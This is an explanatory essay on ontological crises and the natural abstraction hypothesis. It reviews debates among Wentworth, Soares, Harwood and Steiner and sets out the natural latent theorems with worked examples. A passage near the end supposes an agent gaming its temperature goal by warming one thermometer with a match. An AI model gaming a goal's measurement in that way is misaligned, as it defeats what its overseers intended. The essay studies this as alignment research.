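Diamond is about as physical a concept as electrons are, so if Yudkowsky's later view is correct, a capable AI probably will have something like it. That would help with MIRI's diamond maximizer, but Yudkowsky chose diamond to set aside the complexity of human values. He describes both human values and corrigibility as heavily reflective, so on his view an AI is less likely to share the concepts behind the goals people would actually want to give it.

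The category of reflective concepts is rather blurry. When someone in the thread asked for examples, another participant classed "easy to understand" and "appealing" as reflective, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as non-reflective. A third disagreed about "marriage", because people weigh religious and legal criteria differently. After an annulment, a Catholic priest may say a couple were never married, while their neighbour may say they were.

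A more serious challenge, also from the thread, is that someone studying an intelligent alien species could learn to predict what its members found easy to understand without finding the same things easy. To a machine, what humans find easy to understand is a fact about its environment, much like what bears eat. A machine that needs to predict people has a reason to learn this fact.

That reply seems strong enough to show that people and machines could share reflective concepts. But the machine then has two concepts where a person has one, because it can distinguish what is easy for humans from what is easy for itself. A programmer who asks for plans that are "easy to understand" needs the goal to refer to what is easy for humans. The machine may also have learned that concept only well enough for prediction, which might not be well enough for a goal.

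### Soares's verdict

In July 2022, Soares reviewed a series of alignment plans to see which addressed what he considers the hard part of the problem. He calls it the sharp left turn, the point at which an AI's abilities begin to generalise far beyond its training and its alignment doesn't keep up. He wrote the review as dialogues with imaginary versions of other researchers, and warns that he has probably misrepresented them. In the dialogues, he tells several of them that they are assuming the hard problem away.

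Soares exempts Wentworth from this criticism, telling the imaginary Wentworth, "This does seem to me like it's trying to attack the actual problem!" He takes Wentworth's guess to be that objective facts about the world do much to determine which concepts are useful, and that people who understood this objectivity could learn to read the concepts of even an alien mind. Soares thinks the guess is wrong, "at least in the second clause". If it were right, people could identify an AI's concepts even as the AI's ontology changed. He calls that step one in the larger challenge of directing the AI's motivations at the content of a chosen concept.

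So Soares sees Wentworth as working on finding and rebinding, with aiming still to come. This is much friendlier than accusing Wentworth of assuming the hard part away, as Soares readily accuses others of doing.

Soares left his reasons for doubting Wentworth for later, but in the same review he criticizes a different plan with an analogy that bears on the second claim. In the analogy, researchers scan the brains of our ancestors throughout evolution. They learn to decode the visual cortex, and their tools work well up through the primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the tools that worked on vision can't decode thoughts about topology. Similarly, a machine could develop concepts that its makers' tools can't decode just as it becomes dangerous.

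The analogy is better evidence about new concepts than about old ones. People who learn topology don't lose their concept of food, and a researcher who had located that concept in an earlier brain might well find it again. That might be enough for a diamond maximizer, but it would be less reassuring if the goal depended on concepts, such as truthfulness, that people only acquired after the jump. Soares makes a related point when he calls truth a more fraught target than diamond. Its definition involves the operators' mental states, and someone has to decide which translations of the AI's foreign concepts would count as manipulating the operators.

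Soares explains his doubts at more length in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023). He arrived at much the same hope independently while working at MIRI, and he illustrates it with a version of Wentworth's gas. Someone with nearly perfect knowledge of the starting conditions and enough computing power could simulate the box and predict the velocity of a single particle far in the future. Everyone else has to use the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the standard spread of velocities for a gas with a given average energy. Soares calls the range of ability between these two cases a "vast barren plateau", where being cleverer doesn't improve the prediction.

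The hope is that windows and trees are at least somewhat like energy. One of Soares's two main doubts is that a theorem of Wentworth's he examined applied only to an infinite number of variables, while there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth replied that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite approximations. This criticism doesn't automatically apply to natural latents, whose conditions can hold approximately.

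The other doubt would remain even if the mathematics were fixed. Soares guesses that once "natural abstraction" is defined loosely enough to include windows, there will be "lots and lots" of them. A mind's architecture, training and objectives would then heavily influence which ones it pays attention to.

### A game with 36 pixels

Alfred Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that when two systems converge on the same abstractions, the reason is almost entirely that the systems are alike. Harwood also argues that a defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis can explain away nearly any failure to converge by pointing to some difference between the systems.

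His clearest case is a game on a six-by-six grid of black or white pixels. The player sees the whole grid, moves a cursor one pixel at a time, and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million steps, the player gets a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. One program that plays perfectly lists instructions for each of the 36 pixels. It wastes memory but needs no concept of a half. If training penalised long programs, it would probably produce a shorter one that sorted the pixels into "top half" and "bottom half" and treated each group alike.

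A second system has the same penalty and differs only in its goal. It gets points for white pixels around the outer rim and black pixels in the inner four-by-four square. It sees the same grid through the same senses and has the same memory limits. Harwood expects it to form the concepts "rim" and "middle" and to have no use for "top half". He ran no experiment, but there is no obvious reason to doubt his prediction.

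Wentworth answered in the comments, and he accepted only one of Harwood's conditions outright.

| What must be similar, according to Harwood | His example | Wentworth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Senses | With a colour camera a system can form the concept "blue", and with a black-and-white one it can't | Not needed, but the more the senses differ, the more capable the systems must be. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves and still found both concepts useful |
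| Environment | An isolated islander has no concept of a laptop | Needed |
| Constraints | Only the system with limited memory forms "top half" | Not needed, if the constraints reward fairly general abilities and the system acquires them |
| Goals | "Top half" against "rim" | Not needed, on the same condition |

Wentworth adds that a failure to converge across different goals and constraints is one of the main things that would falsify the hypothesis. The pixel game doesn't test this, because he predicts convergence only for systems with general abilities, and neither of Harwood's systems needs them. Wentworth can therefore accept everything Harwood says about those systems. For weaker systems, he claims only that each will use some subset of the natural abstractions in its environment. These form a discrete set, so he doesn't expect agents to use a continuum of slightly different concepts.

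Harwood asked defenders of the hypothesis what would count as evidence against it, and complained that people kept agreeing with his examples without treating them as a problem. The condition about generality could make this worse, because if the only sign that a system lacks general abilities is that it lacks our concepts, no system can count as a counterexample. To avoid this, someone has to measure generality separately, for instance by how many unfamiliar tasks the system can do, and then check its concepts.

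One repair Harwood proposes, which he credits to a colleague named Alex, is to quantify "similar". Small changes in a goal might barely alter an agent's concepts, and it might take an enormously different goal to alter them a lot. Another is to prove that an agent can't pursue a goal any better than at random unless the goal is about natural abstractions. This result would be very useful in an ontological crisis, because any goal an agent had been pursuing successfully would be about something a better model should also contain. Harwood knew of no such work.

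A commenter suggested putting both players on the same board. They want different colours on exactly half of the squares, so each would keep undoing the other's work. To predict this, the first player would have to learn about rims and the second about halves. This seems the most promising reply for an AI that shares a world with people. People act on their concepts, so a machine that has to predict events must learn many of these concepts even if its own goal doesn't use them. But it would learn them as facts about the other player, which helps it find the concept but gives it no reason to want a white rim.

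### Cheap, but not compulsory

Wentworth claims that reasoning which is both efficient and correct uses natural abstractions. Replying to Harwood that an agent can't model the world without them would go further than Wentworth does. An agent could always reason correctly at a lower level, for example by simulating everything down to quantum physics, but it would need exponentially more computing power or far more data. It could also use concepts that don't fit the world, but it would then make mistakes.

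The gas example shows how much this concedes. Another critic had argued to Wentworth that pressure is a useful concept only to someone who cares about the gas as a whole, and not to someone who cares about the exact position of a single particle. Wentworth answered that pressure, volume and temperature would be the right summary even for that second person, because collisions destroy the rest of what they could have known. The precision of people's observations therefore largely determines which features of the gas they can track.

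The critic concluded that natural abstractions depend on what an observer's senses can distinguish, and Wentworth agreed. For a gas, this concession weakens his case very little, because any observer short of omniscient ends up on Soares's plateau, whatever its senses. The concession matters more for a window or a tree, where a better-equipped observer could track and use a great deal of intermediate detail.

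Wentworth also replies that some goals reward general intelligence. He compares them to a video game in which the players learn only late in the game what they must do to win. Until then, it makes sense to collect resources, gather information and build tools useful for many purposes. An agent in that position would learn many abstractions and how to pick up new ones when it needed them, as people did when they built thermal cameras. Even if an AI developed a goal about "molecular squiggles", Wentworth thinks he could probably understand the concept once he paid attention to it.

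This reply is plausible, but it changes the claim. The hypothesis began as a prediction about which concepts minds will use, while the reply is partly about concepts that minds could learn if they had a reason to. Harwood makes a similar point about honeybees. People can understand the dance that bees use to tell each other where to find flowers, but only because some wanted to understand it and studied it for years.

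In an ontological crisis, the difference between using a concept and being able to learn it could be decisive. Suppose a diamond maximizer has moved to a new model that has no variable for diamond. It could form the concept again, but its reason to do so would have been its goal, which no longer refers to anything. Wentworth can reply that a general agent will already be tracking the most broadly useful concepts, so it would never have dropped diamond. That may well be true of diamond, which is useful for cutting tools and much else, but the reply is weakest for concepts that mattered to the agent only because it valued them.

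### Too many concepts, and too little searching

Even if natural abstractions exist, there may be too many of them to single out human values. Charlie Steiner points out in *One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them* (2022) that people have several ways of talking about one another, each with its own building blocks, and use the phrase "human values" for more than one of the resulting concepts. Steiner thinks that if any of these concepts is natural, probably nearly all of them are, and they might even form a continuum. The structure of the world would then largely determine the target concept, but the plan needed it to do so almost entirely. Programmers would have to choose their examples much more carefully and apply a higher standard when telling good results from bad ones.

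This is the problem of the mined diamonds with more candidate concepts. *Reply To: "Take 4"*, a LessWrong response to Steiner's post (the fourth in a series), argues that an AI will use the most natural concept in each cluster, so the others need not cause problems. That would help people predict what an AI will represent, but the most natural concept might not be the one they want, and the response guesses that for values it isn't. Wentworth's discrete set would be more useful here than Steiner's continuum, because programmers could in principle inspect distinct alternatives one at a time, whereas neighbouring concepts on a continuum would be too close to tell apart. Neither Wentworth nor Steiner offers much evidence about whether the concepts form a discrete set or a continuum.

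Steiner also worries that real minds are lazy. Once a neural network has found one way to solve a problem, a second way usually doesn't improve its score, so training stops pushing it toward one. Which solution it finds first can depend on the random numbers it started with. A concept could therefore be useful to almost any mind and still be missing from a particular network, or from people. Some training methods encourage more exploration, but a network that finds a better solution may lose the old one. But laziness is efficient, and it may keep a network away from strange and hostile solutions.

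Steiner distinguishes useful concepts from vital ones, which a system must have to do some task at all. Training does push networks towards vital concepts, and people can check for them by measuring how well the network performs. But he suspects that the vital concepts are things like "discrete object", not anything as specific as human values.

Wentworth replied that he means something in between. He defines natural abstractions as those that distributed systems converge on when the systems are produced by local selection pressures, such as evolution or the training of neural networks. A concept can meet this definition without being indispensable, and a useful concept can fail to meet it because a search that proceeds by small improvements never reaches it.

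This meets the objection mostly by definition. If trained networks regularly miss a useful concept, that concept isn't natural in Wentworth's sense. The laziness argument can then no longer refute the claim that networks converge on natural abstractions, but it can still reduce the number of concepts that count as natural. Someone who wants to give a machine a goal about diamonds or people would have to find out whether those concepts are natural, and can't learn this from the definition.

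## What the natural latent theorems prove

If we define natural abstractions as whatever concepts minds converge on, we still don't know which concepts those are. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) offer a mathematical test. They ask when an agent can be certain that its latents are recoverable from those of any other agent that makes the same predictions, however strange the other agent's model is. The same question arises in an ontological crisis, where the old and new models take the place of the two agents' models.

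Two models can make the same testable predictions and still have completely different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell credit the philosopher W. V. O. Quine with popularising this point in 1975.

A coin provides a simple case. Alice believes that the coin has a fixed bias, and that before the first flip every bias between 0 and 1 was equally likely. Bob believes that the results come from a Pólya urn, which starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". Each flip is a random draw from the urn, and the drawn ball goes back in with a new one of the same kind. In Alice's model past flips are only evidence about the bias, while in Bob's there is no bias and each flip changes the odds of the next. Yet every possible sequence has the same probability in both models, so no experiment with flips could decide between them. For example, after h heads in n flips, the chance of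 another head is (h + 1)/(n + 2) in both. If Alice had a goal about the coin's bias, it would be hard to say what the goal referred to in Bob's model.

### Mediation and redundancy

The agents in the paper are also called Alice and Bob. Each has a probabilistic model, Mᴬ or Mᴮ, with its own latents. They agree on some way to divide the observables in question into at least two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as two batches of coin flips. They also satisfy agreement on observables, which means that they assign the same probability to every combination of values:

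P[X₁, X₂ | Mᴬ] = P[X₁, X₂ | Mᴮ]

They can disagree about everything else in the world.

The next condition is mediation. An agent's latent Λ has to account for all of the statistical dependence between X₁ and X₂, so that someone who knows Λ gets no further help in predicting X₂ from learning X₁:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ]

In Alice's model, the bias mediates between two batches of flips. In Bob's model, the urn's contents at the end of the first batch mediate between them, because nothing else about the past affects later draws. The condition is less demanding than it looks because Λ can stand for many variables at once. According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Natural Latents*, the observables need to be independent only in each agent's model, not in reality.

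Redundancy is a much stronger requirement. It means that X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent's value, and so is X₂ alone. In symbols, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A natural latent is one that satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

An informal companion post, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, illustrates this with an art project. An artist draws random green and purple lines, then sends a friend a copy with only the green lines. The friend adds new purple lines at random. The green lines are a natural latent over the two finished pictures. They mediate because the pictures have nothing else in common, and they are redundant because anyone can read them off either picture.

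We can shrink the project until all its probabilities fit in a table. Suppose each picture has only one possible green line and one possible purple line, each with probability 1/2.

| First picture (rows) and second picture (columns) | Green and purple | Green only | Purple only | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green and purple | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Green only | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Purple only | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
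| Blank | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The possible outcomes form two blocks, and the natural latent is which block the pictures are in. The pictures are independent within each block, so the latent satisfies mediation. It satisfies redundancy because outcomes outside the blocks have zero probability, so a picture with a green line never accompanies one without. Every exact natural latent has this structure: some function of X₁ must always equal some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ must be independent given its value.

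Exact natural latents are fragile. If the artist wrongly adds or omits a green line in one copy out of a hundred, all the zeros become small positive numbers and no exact natural latent exists. The interesting cases are approximate, so the theorems require a measure of how badly a latent fails each condition.

Two quantities from information theory do this. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y, in bits, that remains for someone who knows X. If it is zero, X determines Y. The conditional mutual information I(X₁; X₂|Λ) is how much information X₁ and X₂ still give about each other once Λ is known. The mediation error of Λ is I(X₁; X₂|Λ), and its redundancy errors are H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂). In the careless artist example, let Λ be whether the first picture has a green line. The mediation error and H(Λ|X₁) are still zero, but H(Λ|X₂) is about 0.08 bits, because inferring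 Λ from the second picture occasionally gives the wrong answer.

### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The central theorem concerns two latents, Λ and Λ′, that may come from different models. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′.

In the exact case, we can prove by contradiction that any latent that mediates between the two pictures must settle whether there is a green line. Suppose a mediator doesn't settle it. Then for at least one of the mediator's values, each picture might or might not have the line. The pictures are independent once that value is known, so any possible first picture can occur with any possible second picture. There would then be some chance that the first has a green line and the second doesn't, but the table gives that combination a probability of zero.

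*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a post from July 2024, compares the mediator to a pipe that is the only connection between X₁ and X₂, so anything present at both ends must have gone through it.

For the approximate case, we need a bound on how much uncertainty about Λ′ can remain once Λ is known:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂)

The three terms on the right are the mediation error of Λ and the two redundancy errors of Λ′. The proof has five steps.

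1. H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ, X₁). For someone who knows Λ, the uncertainty about Λ′ consists of a part that learning X₁ would remove and a part that it wouldn't.
2. H(Λ′|Λ, X₁) ≤ H(Λ′|X₁). On average, knowing more never increases uncertainty. This takes care of the second part, and leaves I(Λ′; X₁|Λ).
3. I(Λ′; X₁|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′, X₂; X₁|Λ). Λ′ and X₂ together are at least as informative about X₁ as Λ′ is by itself.
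4. I(Λ′, X₂; X₁|Λ) = I(X₂; X₁|Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁|Λ, X₂). This is the chain rule for information. We can count what X₂ reveals about X₁ and then add whatever Λ′ reveals on top. The first term on the right is the mediation error.
5. I(Λ′; X₁|Λ, X₂) ≤ H(Λ′|Λ, X₂) ≤ H(Λ′|X₂). Nobody can learn more about Λ′ than they were uncertain about to begin with, and the rule from step 2 then lets us drop Λ.

Adding the pieces gives the bound on H(Λ′|Λ). If all the errors are zero, H(Λ′|Λ) is zero too, which is the exact theorem. Small errors can only make it slightly larger than zero, so the result still holds approximately when the conditions aren't met exactly.

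Wentworth and Lorell prove the same thing with diagrams. They attach one copy of Λ′ to X₁ and another to X₂, and each copy adds a redundancy error. Since Λ separates X₁ from X₂, it also separates the two copies. Λ′ is therefore independent of itself given Λ, which is possible only if Λ determines Λ′.

### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent

A natural latent can play either role in this theorem. Because it is redundant, every mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. For instance, the whole of the first picture also mediates between the two pictures, but it includes purple lines that don't help predict the second. Because a natural latent mediates, it also determines every redundant latent, so it is the largest redundant latent. In the full-sized art project, the green lines in the left half of the paper are redundant, but they leave the right halves of the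 pictures correlated. The natural latent is the complete set of green lines, which includes those in the left half.

It follows that if two latents are both natural over the same observables, each determines the other. They are isomorphic in the same sense as de Blanc's two models that differ only in their labels. One agent might record temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit, but both would record the same information. If the latents are only approximately natural, knowing one can leave a little uncertainty about the other.

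Wentworth and Lorell think these properties help to explain why minds converge. A system with limited capacity that has to predict some observables from others should tend to keep the smallest summary sufficient for the prediction. A system that can't rely on any single input should tend to track what it can infer from many of them. These intuitions are reasonable, but they aren't part of the theorem.

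The companion post describes a case that the first intuition doesn't explain. A summary of everything dogs have in common would include a typical dog genome, which is about 1.2 gigabytes. People can't remember that much, and for most of history nobody could measure a genome, yet the concept of a dog was still useful. The post treats the reason as an open research question.

### The translation theorem

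Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent Λᴬ is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's latent Λᴮ, whichever mediating latent Bob uses, if and only if Λᴬ is a natural latent.

The "if" direction applies the previous theorem to two agents. Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's mediates, so Bob's determines hers. The agents assign the same probabilities to the observables X₁ and X₂, so if f₁(X₁) always equals f₂(X₂) in Alice's model, it also does in Bob's. Neither model contains both latents, but Bob can calculate f₁(X₁) within his own model, which gives him Alice's latent as a variable he can reason about.

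The proof of the "only if" direction uses two latents Bob could choose, X₁ and X₂. X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, because once X₁ is known, learning X₂ adds no information about it. The guarantee must hold if Bob chooses X₁, so Alice's latent Λᴬ must be a function of X₁. By the same argument, Λᴬ must also be a function of X₂. Λᴬ therefore satisfies redundancy. It also mediates by assumption, so it is natural.

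The Bob with the urn comes very close to using raw data as a latent, though doing so may seem like cheating. After the first batch, the contents of his urn are just a count of that batch's heads and tails.

Readers of *Natural Latents* worked through why the theorem needs each assumption. It has to assume that Alice's latent mediates, because otherwise she could choose a constant. A latent that always equals 7 is a function of anything Bob might use, so it translates, but it explains nothing. The guarantee also has to hold for every permitted Bob. If it covered only one, he might happen to share Alice's model, and then even a latent that wasn't natural would translate. Finally, there must be at least two observables. With only one, there is no dependence to explain, so Bob could use a constant, from which he couldn't recover anything.

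The theorem's most attractive feature is that Alice only has to check her own model. She needs to know that Bob predicts X₁ and X₂ as she does and that his latents fully explain how they are related, but she doesn't need to know what his latents are. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to check whether a concept is likely to survive in theories nobody has thought of yet. An agent facing an ontological crisis could check in advance whether its goal's object will still be recoverable from a better model. The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but not always errors in agreement on observables.

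The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent contains the information in Alice's, but not that he stores it in the same form, and the function that recovers it could be very complicated. Even the encrypting mind that Wentworth imagined would satisfy the theorem, because an encrypted copy of X₁ still mediates if Bob has the key. So the theorem rules out the worst case for *rebinding*, a new model that lacks the information, but a programmer would still have to find that information in the model.

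The exact proof suggests one way for Alice to translate a value of Bob's latent into a value of her own. She can have his model generate an X₁ that could occur with that value, then apply her own f₁. Any X₁ the model might produce will give the same answer. Alice doesn't have to understand how Bob represents anything, but she needs to know which of his variables mediate and be able to run his model from them. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge a similar gap when they discuss communication. They write that the equivalence of natural latents makes translation possible in principle, but the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

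### Two thousand coin flips

The paper gives a numerical example of its central theorem. Someone flips a coin of unknown bias Λ in two batches of 1,000 flips, X₁ and X₂, with every bias equally likely at the start. Λ′ is the median of the first batch, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, so it records which side came up more often.

The bias mediates exactly because, once it is known, one batch of flips doesn't help predict another. The first batch determines its own median, Λ′, so H(Λ′|X₁) is zero. The remaining term, H(Λ′|X₂), is the uncertainty about that median for someone who has seen only the second batch.

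With a uniform prior, the number of heads in the second batch is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000. For each of these 1,001 numbers, we can calculate the probability that the first batch came out mostly heads, convert it to an entropy, and average the results. If the second batch has 700 heads, the first almost certainly came out mostly heads. The first batch's majority is seriously in doubt only when the second batch is close to an even split. The average entropy is 0.058 bits.

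A rough calculation supports this. A thousand flips measure the bias to within about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, in either direction. Biases that close to one half make up about 6% of the possibilities, and there the majority is nearly a fair coin toss, with about one bit of entropy. Multiplying the two gives a prediction of roughly 0.06 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell state their general bound as the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here that is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. They leave the proof of a tighter bound as an exercise, and a reader posted the solution. One of the two redundancy errors is zero, so the total is only 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is lower still, about 0.041 bits by direct calculation. Someone who knows the exact bias has to allow for chance in only one batch, while someone who knows the second batch has to allow for chance in both.

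The median is redundant to a good approximation, but it mediates poorly, so it is not a natural latent. Knowing that both batches came out mostly heads doesn't tell us whether to expect 510 heads or 990. The table compares the median with finer summaries of the first batch. The 0.058 comes from the paper, and the other figures are approximate calculations from the same probabilities. With no latent, the batches share about 3.9 bits.

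| Summary of the first batch | Redundancy error, from the second batch (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Which side came up more often | 0.058 | 2.9 |
| Share of heads, sorted into ten equal ranges | 0.44 | 1.0 |
| Exact number of heads | 6.1 | 0 |

Finer summaries mediate better but are harder to reconstruct from the other batch. The July 2024 post calls a die's bias a natural latent "to reasonable precision", but the approximation can be rough. In the table, ten ranges leave about a quarter of what the batches share unexplained. Longer batches would help by allowing finer ranges without increasing the redundancy error.

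Alice's goal is about the coin's bias, which in her model is a number with infinitely many decimal places. No finite batch of flips can determine the exact bias, so it is not redundant. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that Bob's urn determines it, and in fact the urn doesn't. But the urn does contain the approximate bias, so if Alice's goal only requires knowing whether the coin favours heads, she can pass the goal on to Bob almost intact.

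### Temperature, and cases with no natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example from physics is temperature. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states (the position and velocity of every molecule) of two chunks of a gas at equilibrium. The chunks are far apart and each has a great many molecules, but they are small compared with the container. Temperature satisfies approximate redundancy because either chunk alone gives a very precise estimate of it, and the two estimates are nearly the same. It satisfies approximate mediation because molecular chaos removes almost any other connection between the chunks, so they are approximately independent given the temperature.

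The translation theorem implies that any agent that makes the same predictions about the two chunks and fully explains how they are related must have latents that approximately determine the temperature. This is a more precise version of Wentworth's earlier claim that people, aliens and machines would all summarise a gas the same way.

Which latent is natural depends on the arrangement, and on what counts as X₁ and X₂. The companion post goes through several cases:

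- In a sealed, isolated container, the gas's average energy is natural over its states at two well-separated times, as well as over distant chunks at the same time.
- If a piston can compress the gas and heat can flow in and out, the temperature, pressure and number of molecules per unit volume together form a natural latent over distant chunks at one time. The ideal gas law allows anyone to calculate each of these from the other two, so any pair will do just as well.
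- If two such pistons push against each other, the gases inside can have different temperatures and densities, and only the pressure is natural across the pair. If they exchange heat instead, it is the temperature.

Two agents who are relating different parts of the world can therefore use different natural latents. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only once they have agreed on X₁ and X₂.

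The division into parts can also determine whether there is a natural latent at all. Suppose X₁, X₂ and X₃ are single flips of a coin with unknown bias. The bias mediates between them, but one flip isn't enough to estimate it. To be redundant, any latent would have to be computable from the first flip alone, so it would be either a constant or equivalent to that flip. A constant fails to mediate because the flips stay correlated, with each result making the same result more likely next time. A latent equivalent to the first flip isn't redundant because the second flip barely predicts the first. With a uniform prior on the bias, it leaves 0.92 of the original one bit of uncertainty. So there is no natural latent over three flips, although there is an approximate one over two large batches from the same coin.

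Everyday concepts often need the same treatment. We can't learn what dogs are generally like from one dog, because it may have only three legs. In the companion post, X₁ and X₂ are large random groups of dogs, and the natural latent consists of the statistical properties that could be estimated from either group. The groups need to be varied, and close relatives split between them would add correlations that have nothing to do with dogs in general. Grouping also improves the error bounds. Treating 1,000 die rolls as separate observables gives a weak bound, because the errors add up across them, while treating them as two groups of 500 gives a much better one.

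Wentworth reached these results in stages. His Telephone Theorem, from 2021, is about a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before, as in the children's game of telephone. Information about the start of the chain can only shrink along the way, and in the limit of an infinitely long chain, the only information that survives is in quantities that each variable passes on unchanged. This is the mathematics behind the nested boundaries he described on AXRP. The first formulation of natural latents, in 2023, replaced the infinite chain with conditions that a finite set of variables could satisfy approximately. Its version of redundancy was weaker than the present one. X₁ and X₂ had to provide the same information about the latent, but they didn't have to determine its value. For example, a foggy bathroom mirror and goose pimples might give the same rough indication of how warm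 a room is and still leave the exact temperature unknown. A latent like this is "stochastic", whereas one that the observables determine is "deterministic". Wentworth and Lorell's March 2025 write-up of the theory still used stochastic latents, so Bob's latent might fix only the probabilities of Alice's. The September paper requires deterministic latents, which gives a much cleaner guarantee but appears to cover fewer cases. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a proof announced in August 2025, was meant to close that gap, but it was later withdrawn because one of its steps was invalid.

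## Whether the theorems' assumptions hold in a crisis

In an ontological crisis, Alice is the agent before it changes its model and Bob is the same agent afterwards. The translation theorem protects her goal under four assumptions. The old and new models must make the same predictions about some observables and divide those observables into parts in the same way. The new model's latents must mediate between the parts, and each part must nearly determine what the goal is about.

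Wentworth and Lorell require the old and new models to make the same predictions only about X₁ and X₂. The models can disagree about other things, as they usually will, since agents usually change models because the old one predicted badly. So the agent has to find observables that both models predict alike and that also reveal the object of its goal.

### The corridor again

We can test by hand whether the assumptions hold in de Blanc's corridor, where an agent that wants to stand at the right end learns that the corridor has five squares, not four. The agent can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither.

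| Start and presses | Prediction of the four-square model | Prediction of the five-square model |
|---|---|---|
| Left end, three presses right | Right end | Neither |
| Left end, one press left | Left end | Left end |
| Right end, one press left | Neither | Neither |
| Random inner square, one press left | Left end with probability 1/2 | Left end with probability 1/3 |

In the first row, each model gives probability 1 to a signal that the other gives probability 0, so the KL divergence between them is infinite. A theorem that allowed for small disagreements between models wouldn't cover this case.

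Now suppose the agent starts at either end with equal probability. Let X₁ be its signal at the start and X₂ its signal after one press left. If it starts at the left end, it stays there and gets the left-end signal twice. If it starts at the right end, it gets the right-end signal and then neither, because one step from the right end is an inner square in both corridors. Both models give each of these sequences a probability of 1/2. We can work out the starting end from either signal alone, and once we know it, neither signal helps us predict the other. The starting end is therefore an exact natural latent. Any new model that makes the same predictions about these two signals and has latents that mediate between them must contain it.

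A goal about the second square from the left is harder to protect. The signal at the start is the same in every inner square, so X₁ no longer determines anything. The agent could use two other observables, the signal after pressing left and the signal after pressing left, right, left. In the old four-square model, both show the left end if the agent started in square 2 and neither end if it started in square 3, so the starting square is an exact natural latent. But the longer corridor has three inner squares, so if every inner square is equally likely, the models disagree about X₁ (last row of the table).

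We can restore agreement by adjusting the starting probabilities. If the agent has a 1/2 chance of starting in new square 2, with squares 3 and 4 sharing the rest, the theorem applies and old square 2 translates into new square 2. The theorem also applies to the mirror-image experiment, which begins with a press right and gives new square 4 the 1/2 chance, but there old square 2 translates into new squares 2 and 3 together. Each translation is correct for its own experiment. They differ over the middle square, new square 3, which de Blanc's search split about evenly between two old squares. The same starting probabilities can fit both experiments only if the agent never starts in that square.

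### Goals that were never in danger

The right end has its own signal, so perhaps it needed no protection. The same worry applies to every exact natural latent. Redundancy requires Λ = f₁(X₁), so an agent with a goal about Λ could have defined that goal in terms of the observable X₁ from the start, and no change of model would have left the goal undefined. A sceptic could conclude that the theorem protects only goals that didn't need protection.

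De Blanc's example of an agent that wants to keep a region at a certain temperature suggests that this is too harsh. The agent loses its definition of temperature when it adopts quantum mechanics. Let X₁ and X₂ be the readings of two good thermometers in the region. Classical and quantum physics predict nearly the same readings under ordinary conditions, and either reading nearly determines the temperature. If the readings are also nearly independent given the temperature, and the models agree closely enough, the theorem implies that the agent's new model still contains the temperature. An agent that had only the old definition couldn't have known this.

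The sceptic still has a good point, because the agent's actions could break the theorem's conditions. An agent with a goal about one thermometer's reading could satisfy it by warming that thermometer with a match. The readings would then differ, and f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) would give different temperatures. The redundancy and agreement in the theorem are properties of a particular probability distribution, which an agent changes by pursuing a goal. For safety, the conditions would have to hold under whatever plans the agent considers, including strange ones, and the theorem doesn't establish whether they do.

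So the theorem is useful for goals about things that leave several separate traces in what both models predict alike. These things probably include temperature, and diamond if two different tests can each identify it. They don't include the inner square, except in carefully arranged experiments. A reader of the September 2025 paper raised the same difficulty about people, who often care about things that typical sensor readings don't come close to determining.

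### When the models almost agree

When an agent improves its model, the new predictions will often be close to the old ones but not identical. The theorems do not always hold under such small disagreements, as one of the paper's authors acknowledged in reply to readers.

A latent that is natural for one agent can be much less so for another, even when their predictions barely differ. Suppose Alice is certain that two cameras always produce identical images of a million bits, and considers every possible image equally likely. Bob agrees, except that he thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the second image is unrelated to the first. If Alice is right, Bob's model predicts only about 0.0014 bits worse than hers. For Alice, the image is an exact natural latent. For Bob, the second image still mediates between the two, but it leaves about 1,000 bits of uncertainty about the first. Doubling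 the size of the images would double that uncertainty, while the difference in prediction would stay at 0.0014 bits.

A thousand bits is only 0.1% of the image, and Bob can still recover Alice's latent 99.9% of the time. That would be fine for many purposes, but it is less reassuring when an agent searches hard for ways to achieve its goal, because the search might favour the rare situations where the translation fails.

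One reader pointed out that if approximate agreement were enough, then in any domain where a superintelligence predicted only slightly better than people do, its concepts would have to map approximately onto ours. Another suggested establishing the correspondence while the two models agree and then letting the AI learn more. The author replied that he expected such updates to run into the same lack of robustness.

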